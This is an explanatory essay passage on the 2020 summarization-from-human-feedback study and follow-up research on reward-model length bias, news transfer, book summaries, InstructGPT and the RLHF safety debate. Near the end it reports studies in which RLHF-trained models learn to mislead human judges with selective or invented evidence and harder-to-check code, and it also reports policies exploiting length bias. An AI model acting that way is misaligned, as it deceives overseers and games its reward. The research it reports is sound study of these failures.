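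People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, about the same as on the Reddit posts, yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

This doesn't mean that the 2020 gains also came mostly from length. With the 48-token limit, the policy could gain much less by writing longer summaries, and the 2020 reward model agreed with labelers about 70% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the WebGPT reward model.

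Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies during PPO, including a length penalty, a stronger KL penalty and leaving out long answers. These often shortened the answers but always lowered the reward too, and in some cases the policy failed to learn at all. They also balanced the training comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where the answers became shorter than the supervised model's and judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

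### The same correction for chatbots

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied a regression much like the 2020 one to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Their regression estimates a separate length effect for each chatbot, which removes one of the 2020 method's main assumptions. It also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction and uses a length term that levels off, so that very large length differences have little more effect than large ones. As in the 2020 study, they set the length term to zero to get the corrected win rate.

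They also tested the correction by changing length directly, which the 2020 team had not done. The baseline model's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, but that comparison covers only 38 models and the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

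Dubois and colleagues also showed how the method can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression attributes the bad results to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at full length. The resulting answers scored 3.7% without the length correction and 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score. This is an extreme case of the extrapolation problem in the 2020 correction. The later method still treats useful detail and padding alike.

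### Length bias in 2026

Developers now often try to remove length bias, but it persists in current reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school math problems. They had a language model expand correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the short and long versions above a wrong answer equally often, but all five showed a significant difference. The oldest favored long answers, while several newer ones overcorrected and penalized them, so they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

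As with hedging, removing one direction from the hidden states reduced these gaps. When the team used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to new math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that policies still exploit reward models' preference for long answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward lowered task performance at every strength they tried, because a policy can raise its reward by writing shorter answers, even bad ones. They instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer than others to the same prompt, so an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. In their tests, this method shortened answers while matching the performance of ordinary training. It suits rewards that are never negative. The 2020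 scores average zero for the reference summaries, so bad summaries can score below zero, and the method would favor longer versions of them unless someone first shifted the scores upward.

Correcting for length can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so the harm would not have been visible from that test alone.

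One plausible reason for the rise in confidence is that dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" shortens an answer and earns it a higher score from reward models that penalize hedging. The rise was small, though, and the experiment used only one chatbot and one reward model. The shorter answers might also explain part of the loss of accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a mixed set of prompts. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers among those to the same prompt, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original. The comparison within a prompt matters more because best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt.

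They proved that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. They surveyed 30 studies of such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out replacement. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then checking the resulting answers for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

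## Testing the models on news articles

About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, so the human-feedback models might have learned to summarize little besides personal dilemmas. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues had them summarize CNN/DM news articles, which OpenAI described as more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style.

The results bear on whether the policy trained on Reddit posts writes good news summaries, and separately on whether the reward model trained on Reddit comparisons can distinguish good news summaries from bad ones. The policy could do well even if the reward model did badly, because the policy never trained on news and only applied what it had learned on Reddit.

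### How the news test worked

The models' supervised fine-tuning, human comparisons and reinforcement learning used only Reddit posts, but their pretraining data included news articles. The test therefore shows whether preferences learned on Reddit carry over to a kind of text seen in pretraining, but not how the models would perform on an entirely new kind.

The models received an article followed by "TL;DR:", with a limit of 512 tokens. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports that the dataset's CNN articles average about 760 words and its Daily Mail articles about 650, which is very roughly 850 to 1,000 tokens. The Reddit-trained models therefore typically received only about the first half of an article, while the supervised models trained on CNN/DM could accept up to 1,999 tokens. News stories usually begin with the main facts, so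 the shorter limit probably did limited harm, but it put the Reddit-trained models at some disadvantage.

Labelers rated each news summary on the same 1-to-7 scales they had used for some of the Reddit summaries. On Reddit they had mostly chosen between two summaries, but such comparisons would have been hard to interpret here because the transferred models wrote about half as many tokens as models trained on CNN/DM. The researchers asked labelers to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran, since the reference summaries were originally bullet points, and less weight to whether a summary matched the article's purpose.

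### Ratings of the summaries

The last column of the table shows how much the overall rating rose, on average, with each additional 100 characters among summaries from the same source.

| Source of summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3B | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
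| Pretrained only, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised on CNN/DM, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, 11B, fine-tuned on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

The larger human-feedback model scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised Reddit model of the same size, but its summaries were also 48 characters longer. At the rates in the last column, the extra length would add between 0.18 and 0.42 points, so it could explain between a fifth and a half of the gap. The smaller human-feedback model also beat the larger supervised Reddit model, as it had on Reddit posts.

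Supervised training on Reddit posters' summaries doesn't seem to have helped with news. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained scored slightly higher than the model of the same size that was also trained on those summaries, though the researchers gave the pretrained model an advantage by filling its prompt with examples of articles and good summaries. The result still makes it more likely that the human-feedback model's score came from the feedback rather than the supervised training before it.

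Copying doesn't explain the score either. By the two-word measure the researchers used on Reddit, the larger human-feedback model copied 51% of its text from the article, compared with 57% for the supervised Reddit model and 69% for T5.

One of the randomly chosen examples is about a crying toddler whose family had to leave a flight. The smaller human-feedback model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", and a labeler gave its summary 4 for accuracy and 3 overall. The larger one wrote that the airline had said the action was justified, and its summary got 7 for accuracy and 6 overall. The smaller model had presented the airline's defense of itself as fact, which is a more serious mistake in a news summary than in most summaries of Reddit posts.

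### "Nearly as good" or better

According to the paper, the human-feedback summaries were nearly as good as the reference summaries. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that people rated them higher than the references after a correction for length. Both claims come from the same ratings. The paper's claim fits the uncorrected averages, which were 5.25 for the human-feedback summaries and 5.54 for the references. The claim in the announcement depends on an estimate of what the model would have scored with longer summaries.

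For news, the researchers corrected for length with a linear regression that predicts the 1-to-7 rating, in place of the logistic regression they had used for Reddit comparisons. The simplest way to see what such a correction does is to extend the larger human-feedback model's own trend. Its summaries were 139 characters shorter than the references, so at 0.87 points per 100 characters the predicted rating at equal length is

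5.25 + 1.39 × 0.87 ≈ 6.5

This would put the model almost a point above the references. But the lengths of its summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above its average. The ratings are therefore almost no evidence of how well it writes at that length.

The same arithmetic gives absurd results in other cases. It predicts a score of about 6.8 for the smaller human-feedback model, which would make it better than the larger one. For the larger model, it predicts 7.9 on a scale that stops at 7 if summaries are 475 characters long, the length of the article's first three sentences. Extra length must add less to the score at some point, but we can't tell from the data where.

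Estimating the references' score at 175 characters is safer, because their lengths varied much more and 175 characters is only 1.2 standard deviations below their average. Each source's own rate would give scores at that length of about 5.35 for the references, 5.5 for T5 and 4.9 for the supervised CNN/DM model. The human-feedback model's 5.25 would then be well above the supervised CNN/DM model's score, roughly level with the references' and a little below T5's. This agrees with the paper's chart of quality against length, on which the human-feedback model nearly matches T5 for summaries of similar length.

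When scores are corrected for length, the human-feedback model scores higher than the references only if an extra 100 characters is worth more than about 0.21 points. Every source in the table except the references has a higher rate than that, so a correction using one rate for all sources would probably favor the model, as OpenAI reported. The ratings support calling the model's summaries about as good as the references for their length, but they don't show that the model could write better ones at the references' length.

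### Why the reference summaries are a low bar

Labelers gave the first three sentences of the article an average rating of 6.23, the highest in the table. These extracts were about 50% longer than the references. Stiennon and colleagues used their regression to estimate that extracts of the same length as the references would average 5.68, slightly higher than the references' 5.54. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore be rated no higher than a program that copied the opening of the article.

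The researchers suspected a labeling error, so they checked the ratings themselves. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated the article's first three sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference summary, while the reverse happened only 7 times. The labelers' explanations for those 20 ratings made sense. In 13 cases the reference left out a key point of the article, in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article, and at least three references had both faults.

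The likely cause is that the references are "highlights" from the news sites and were never meant to be summaries. They are often written for someone who has already read the headline, which the dataset leaves out. In one example, a Dutch company hired a pair of pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference mentions what the robots are made of and which artist created them, but not that they dance or that anyone hired them. It scored 3 overall. The supervised CNN/DM model had learned to omit the same kind of context. Its summary said that "Walker" had created the robots for a show, without mentioning the company or the event, and scored 4. The larger human-feedback model stated in one sentence who had hired the robots and why, and scored 5.

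Without the 20 lopsided cases, the references would have scored about half a point higher relative to the first three sentences of each article. That is more than the 0.29-point gap between the references and the human-feedback model, so faults in the dataset could easily matter more than differences between good models. Scoring close to the references, or even above them, is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

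Goyal and colleagues later found more evidence that people want something different from CNN/DM's highlights. They collected 100 CNN articles from the spring of 2022, too recent for the models to have seen, and compared three systems. BRIO was among the best models trained on CNN/DM. T0 was trained on many tasks, including standard summarization datasets. The third was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which they asked for a three-sentence summary. Three people judged the summaries of each article and could pick more than one as best or worst.

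| System | Best by majority vote | Worst by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, following instructions | 58% | 9% |
| BRIO, trained on CNN/DM | 36% | 24% |
| T0, trained on many tasks | 8% | 67% |

BRIO's summaries tended to copy specific figures and names from the start of the article, as the highlights do. GPT-3's included fewer details but covered more of the story. For an article on mortgage rates, BRIO gave the exact average of 5.09%, while GPT-3 mentioned that the central bank was raising interest rates to control inflation. On older articles that had reference summaries, BRIO still scored about 7 ROUGE points higher than GPT-3.

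People differed a lot in their choices. All three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one person chose BRIO. GPT-3's summaries were also about 16% longer, and it was a far larger model than BRIO. Goyal and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the highlights, so the study is indirect evidence against the highlights. They thought a model trained on a large set of good summaries might well beat GPT-3, and that the problem was with datasets built from whatever summary-like text accompanied an article.

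### Whether the reward model can judge news

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward models on news using pairs of summaries from the supervised model trained on CNN/DM. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of the pairs, and labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%. For the smaller reward model, the main text gives 62.4% but the appendix gives 64.8%. The appendix lists 62.4% as the figure for always choosing the longer summary, so the number in the main text is probably a copying error.

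The reward model nearly tied with labelers but still had considerable room to improve. If labelers' errors are random, as the earlier estimate for Reddit assumed, a perfect judge would match about 79% of their labels.

The length rule's success is more troubling because a reward model could score fairly well on these pairs after learning little about news summaries except that labelers like longer ones. The larger reward model beat the rule by only 4 points on news, compared with 13 points on pairs from the Reddit-trained supervised model of the same size. Summaries from the CNN/DM model varied more in length, so a preference for longer text could help more in predicting labelers' choices. The reward model gave the longer news summary the higher score 65% of the time.

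The reward model was probably measuring more than length. On a small set of pairs with several labels each, it matched the majority's choice 80% of the time, compared with 58% for the length rule. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, which implies only about 40 pairs, but the gap is large enough to be fairly convincing.

Huang and colleagues tested their reproduced reward models on the news comparisons OpenAI had released and found almost the same accuracy as on Reddit.

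| Size of reward model | Reddit comparisons | News comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% |

The researchers called this result very encouraging because the models had never trained on news. Moving to news may still have made the models less accurate, since the Reddit test set was unusually varied and hard, while the news comparisons covered only seven pairings of summary sources. The largest model did better when labelers were sure, matching 81% of the most confident news labels but only 57% to 62% of those next to the middle of the scale.

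In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the 2020 comparisons, starting from LLaMA, a public model with 7 billion parameters. It matched the labelers' choices on 75.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of the news ones. Labelers also agree with each other less on news, which lowers the highest possible score. Kirk and colleagues therefore conclude that the reward model transferred almost perfectly. In the 2020 study, agreement between labelers was about 4 points lower on news than on pairs from the larger supervised Reddit model, which is consistent with their conclusion. But length also predicts labelers' choices better on news than on Reddit, so some of the reward model's accuracy on news may have come from length.

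### Later tests of the policies

Kirk and colleagues trained a supervised model and a PPO policy on Reddit, and tried best-of-16 with the supervised model. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit and CNN/DM, followed by PPO and then the supervised model. This supports the 2020 finding that the benefit of human feedback extends to news articles.

All three methods had lower win rates on news, by similar amounts, so the results don't support the stronger idea that training with human feedback makes a summarizer lose less when the subject changes. The supervised model and best-of-16 lost the same amount, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that the models wrote worse summaries, not that the reward model judged them less accurately. If the reward model had also become less accurate, best-of-16 should have dropped more than the supervised model, because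 both problems would have affected it. On a different task, following instructions, PPO held up better than supervised training when the test instructions were very unlike the training ones.

The improvement came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. For the same text, the PPO policy's summaries were much more alike than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different texts were also somewhat more alike, a mild form of the sameness seen in the 2020 study's over-optimized summaries. A stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although the 2020 study used the penalty partly to preserve variety. The loss hardly matters to a reader who wants one good summary of an article, but it matters more to anyone who wants to sample many summaries and choose among them.

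*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* repeated the CNN/DM test with newer models and more training methods. All of the training used Reddit data, including the 2020 comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-5 nano preferred summaries from Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to the reference summaries. GRPO is similar to PPO but has no value network.

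| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45% | 16% |
| Supervised | 60% | 36% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 90% | 58% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44% | 60% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 63% | 59% |

All three methods ended within 2 points of each other on news, so someone who cared only about news would have little reason to prefer GRPO over DPO. The researchers nonetheless conclude that DPO specializes too much in its training domain, because its win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news while GRPO's fell by only 4. DPO's drop is large because it did so well on Reddit. PPO's apparent improvement on news is also less impressive because PPO had made the model worse on Reddit, which the researchers blame partly on unstable training. In the original DPO study, Rafailov and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained summarizers on CNN/DM, and DPO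 kept its lead over PPO there.

Human comparisons of Reddit summaries raised the win rate on news by more than 20 points with all three methods, but the gain depended heavily on the model. The supervised version of OLMo 3, another public model of similar size, won 39% of the time on news, and PPO and GRPO raised that only to 42% and 43%.

The same experiment also tests CNN/DM's highlights. Supervised training of Llama on the highlights gave a win rate of 55% on news. Training it instead on a larger model's summaries of news articles gave 83%, and a tenth of those summaries worked just as well. The judge was an AI model and may favor AI writing. About 10% of the summaries from models trained this way followed a template that opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones, and the judge didn't seem to penalize it. Even so, the 28-point gap suggests that better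 example summaries would have given the 2020 model stronger competition than the highlights did.

### Reward models farther from home

Reddit posts and news articles are both ordinary prose, and good summaries of the two have much in common. Success on news articles is therefore limited evidence of how well reward models would score a different kind of task.

The 2026 study also trained reward models on people's judgments of which answers to questions about cybercrime were safer, then used them to train chatbots and tested those on requests involving violence. After GRPO with such a reward model, a moderation tool passed only 40% of Llama's answers about violence and 44% of its answers about cybercrime. The reward model had barely taught the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests of the kind it was trained on, so the low figure for violence doesn't show a failure to transfer.

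A test with questions and answers from two Reddit forums shows how a judge can miss that a model has failed to adapt. Models trained on answers about engineering seemed to do equally well on cooking questions until the researchers told the AI judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum. The win rates of models trained only on engineering then fell by 3 to 4 points. One of these models had explained putting vegetables under a roasting turkey mainly as a way to manage fat, smoke and fire risk. The 2020 labelers had separate instructions for news, so they were better prepared to notice when a summary suited Reddit but not a newspaper.

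## Using the procedure on tasks that are harder to judge

Stiennon and colleagues thought their method could work on any task where people can compare samples, including dialogue, translation, question answering and music. They most wanted to extend it to tasks where people can't easily tell which sample is better. On those tasks, labelers may overlook errors that make an answer more appealing, and the reward model would then learn to favor those errors.

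Summaries of Reddit posts are easy to judge because a labeler can read the post in a minute or two and check every statement in the summary against it. A 100,000-word novel takes about seven hours to read. For a research question, there may be no single text to check an answer against, and noticing what the answer leaves out can take years of training. A long program can look fine and pass the few tests a reviewer thinks of, yet fail on unusual inputs.

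Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 team, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the summarization results seemed good enough for production. Some of the team therefore began applying the method to OpenAI's products, while others worked on simple settings in which people needed AI help to do the task.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, made book summaries easier to judge by breaking the task into small steps. A program cuts the book into passages short enough for GPT-3, which could read 2,048 tokens at a time. The model summarizes each passage, usually in a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joins the summaries of neighboring passages, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarizes the result. This repeats until one summary remains. At each step, the model also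 receives as many of the preceding summaries as will fit, for context.

Labelers wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared pairs of model summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step, so at the upper levels they were judging summaries of summaries without having read the book. The researchers estimated that a label for a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much as a label for one step. The rest of the training closely followed the 2020 procedure, except that labelers judged how good a summary was for its length, which weakened the incentive to write up to the limit.

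For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters. Slightly more than 5% of its summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but on average the human summaries were much better. At this size, the models trained with human feedback clearly beat the model trained only to imitate labelers' summaries.

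The summaries often read like lists of events. The best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his upbringing and follows his path into politics. The best summary from the human-feedback model starts with his election in 2008. The best one from the imitation model mentions that Obama "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

Some of these faults come from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model didn't have the rest of the chapter and summarized this as a marriage proposal. A labeler who saw only that passage could easily have accepted the summary. Mystery novels are difficult for a similar reason, since a detail may seem trivial until the ending. Errors also build up from one level to the next, and whole-book summaries got much lower ratings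 than summaries at any single step. Training on all levels worked no better than training on just the opening section of each book, so it isn't clear that feedback on the upper levels helped.

The project also came close to supplying the baseline that the 2020 study lacked. Wu and colleagues had the same trained labelers produce both examples and comparisons for the opening passages of books, and used them to train a model with 6 billion parameters. Training on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 examples, but training on 10,000 of each clearly beat imitating 20,000 examples. It also took about two thirds of the labeling time, because writing an example took about three times as long as making a comparison. This suggests that the benefit of human feedback in 2020 wasn't just due to Reddit posters writing careless summaries, although imitation was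 competitive until the model had become fairly good.

### From summaries to general instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the three stages of the 2020 study to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a story, and only about 4% asked for a summary.

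| | 2020 summaries | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for supervised training | 116,722 posts with the posters' TL;DRs | Labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts |
| Human judgments | About 65,000 comparisons of two summaries | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers, for about 33,000 prompts |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 6 billion parameters for every policy |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty | The same, mixed with further pretraining |
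| Labelers | About 80 | About 40 |

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. At first, the researchers shuffled all these pairs together as unrelated examples. The reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together, which also saved a lot of computation because the model had to score each answer only once.

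PPO had made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The further pretraining, which mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, reversed most of this decline without making labelers like the answers less. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two of the reading tests.

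Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. This result is more dramatic than the one from 2020, but GPT-3 was a weaker baseline because it had only been pretrained, while the large model in 2020 had also learned to imitate summaries. InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against a supervised model of the same size is a better test of what human feedback adds to imitation, because that model had learned to imitate answers by paid, trained labelers. Labelers who had contributed no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as those who had.

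The procedure worked on a much wider range of tasks in InstructGPT, but those tasks weren't necessarily harder to judge. The researchers told labelers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and generally to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. One of the clearest gains in accuracy was on tasks like summarization, where labelers could check the answer against the prompt. On these tasks, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained made-up information, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

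Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably reflect what labelers rewarded. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers had instructed labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and described what "some experts believe". The training set contained few questions with false premises, which may explain this mistake.

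It was also less clear whose preferences the labels represented. The labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what customers wanted, and the researchers settled unclear cases. Labelers put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they weren't claiming labelers, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences.

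### Model-written critiques

Labelers may be able to judge more difficult work if a model points out possible flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this with summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were at least four times as long as the longest Reddit posts in the 2020 study. Labelers who saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. When another labeler had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques, so the assisted labelers don't seem to have accepted whatever the model suggested.

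Labelers with critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from labelers working alone. But even with help, labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, but found no clear sign that models were closing the gap between recognizing a flawed summary and explaining what was wrong with it. They had first tried giving labelers help with comparisons, the kind of judgment the 2020 procedure requires, but found that harder to study. They also didn't train a summarizer on the assisted judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how much better such a summarizer would be.

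### Whether the method helped with safety

Researchers now call the general procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano defends his work on it as a first step. He had always expected simple versions to have problems, because the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to judge, and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm. But he writes that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought learning from expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from such judgments. He also thinks researchers learn more by building a system and studying how it fails than by arguing about it in advance.

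The book project is good evidence for this view, since it used the 2020 procedure almost unchanged to study how to judge long texts. Christiano wants researchers to explain which important failure their work would help prevent, and he doesn't claim that all work on RLHF improves safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the method's main effect had been commercial. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't realized how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have worked about as well, and that others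 would soon have developed RLHF anyway.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it had seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment in 2023 as $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Both guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, and neither of them had a way to measure the effect.

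The evidence is better on whether supervised training could have replaced RLHF. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised counterpart suggests that human feedback made a real difference to users, which supports Habryka's side. Later comments cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile behavior had embarrassed the company, as a product without RLHF, but this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it. None of this evidence addresses Christiano's point that someone else would have developed the method. His claim that the work helped safety could also be true even if Habryka is right about its commercial effect.

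A different objection is that RLHF teaches models to look right to the judge. The best evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People then judged the output from before and after PPO, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

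The passage experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the change in results after PPO, in percentage points.

| | Passages, reward from judgments of arguments | Passages, reward from chatbot preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that people approved | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
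| Judgments that were wrong | +15.6 | +7.4 | +14.4 |
| Wrong output that people accepted | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed, but they became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with selective or invented evidence. The programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors that people usually check for. This is worse than the over-optimization in the 2020 study, where the reward model gave high scores to strange summaries that people could see were bad.

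However, the test made judging very difficult. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, around 15 minutes of reading for most people, and even before PPO people were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The programming reward also came from tests rather than a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The results are strong evidence that optimizing against a weak check can make errors harder to spot, but they don't imply the same for short summaries that labelers could check against the post.

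Christiano had acknowledged that RLHF can produce output that looks fine but is bad, but he argued that it also gives researchers realistic examples of this failure to study. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is one such example. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

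### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now combine human comparisons with other sources of reward, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, for example against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, a language model can grade an answer against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) and combine the grades into one reward.

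Automatic checks avoid the problem of persuading a human judge, but they have to be thorough, because some programs passed only the easiest tests. They also don't settle how much to reward other qualities, such as style or length. Rubrics cover more kinds of work, but the reward depends heavily on the model that grades it.

Human comparisons can help improve the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question, using pairs of reports in which people have picked the better one. The model writes several rubrics for a question, and each rubric earns a reward if it scores the preferred report higher than the other. A rubric can earn more for having the right format and for quality, which an AI judge rates. Only the first reward comes directly from human comparisons.

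*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trains the judge. One model writes a rubric, another uses it to choose between two answers, and both learn from whether the choice matches the recorded preference. The 2020 reward model learned from the same kind of data but produced only a number, whereas people can read a rubric's criteria and object to them. A rubric can still inherit the blind spots of whoever made the comparisons, and those blind spots matter more for a research report than for a Reddit summary.

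The large AI laboratories publish less detail about their own training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the training and testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The workers' choices can train a reward model, as in the 2020 study, but developers can also use them to evaluate a finished model. Anthropic says the later training aims to produce an assistant that follows the values in a written constitution.

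OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, and says its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in how it grades output during reinforcement learning. People therefore still supply some of the data and judgments, but OpenAI doesn't say in these descriptions how much of the reward comes from models trained on human comparisons.
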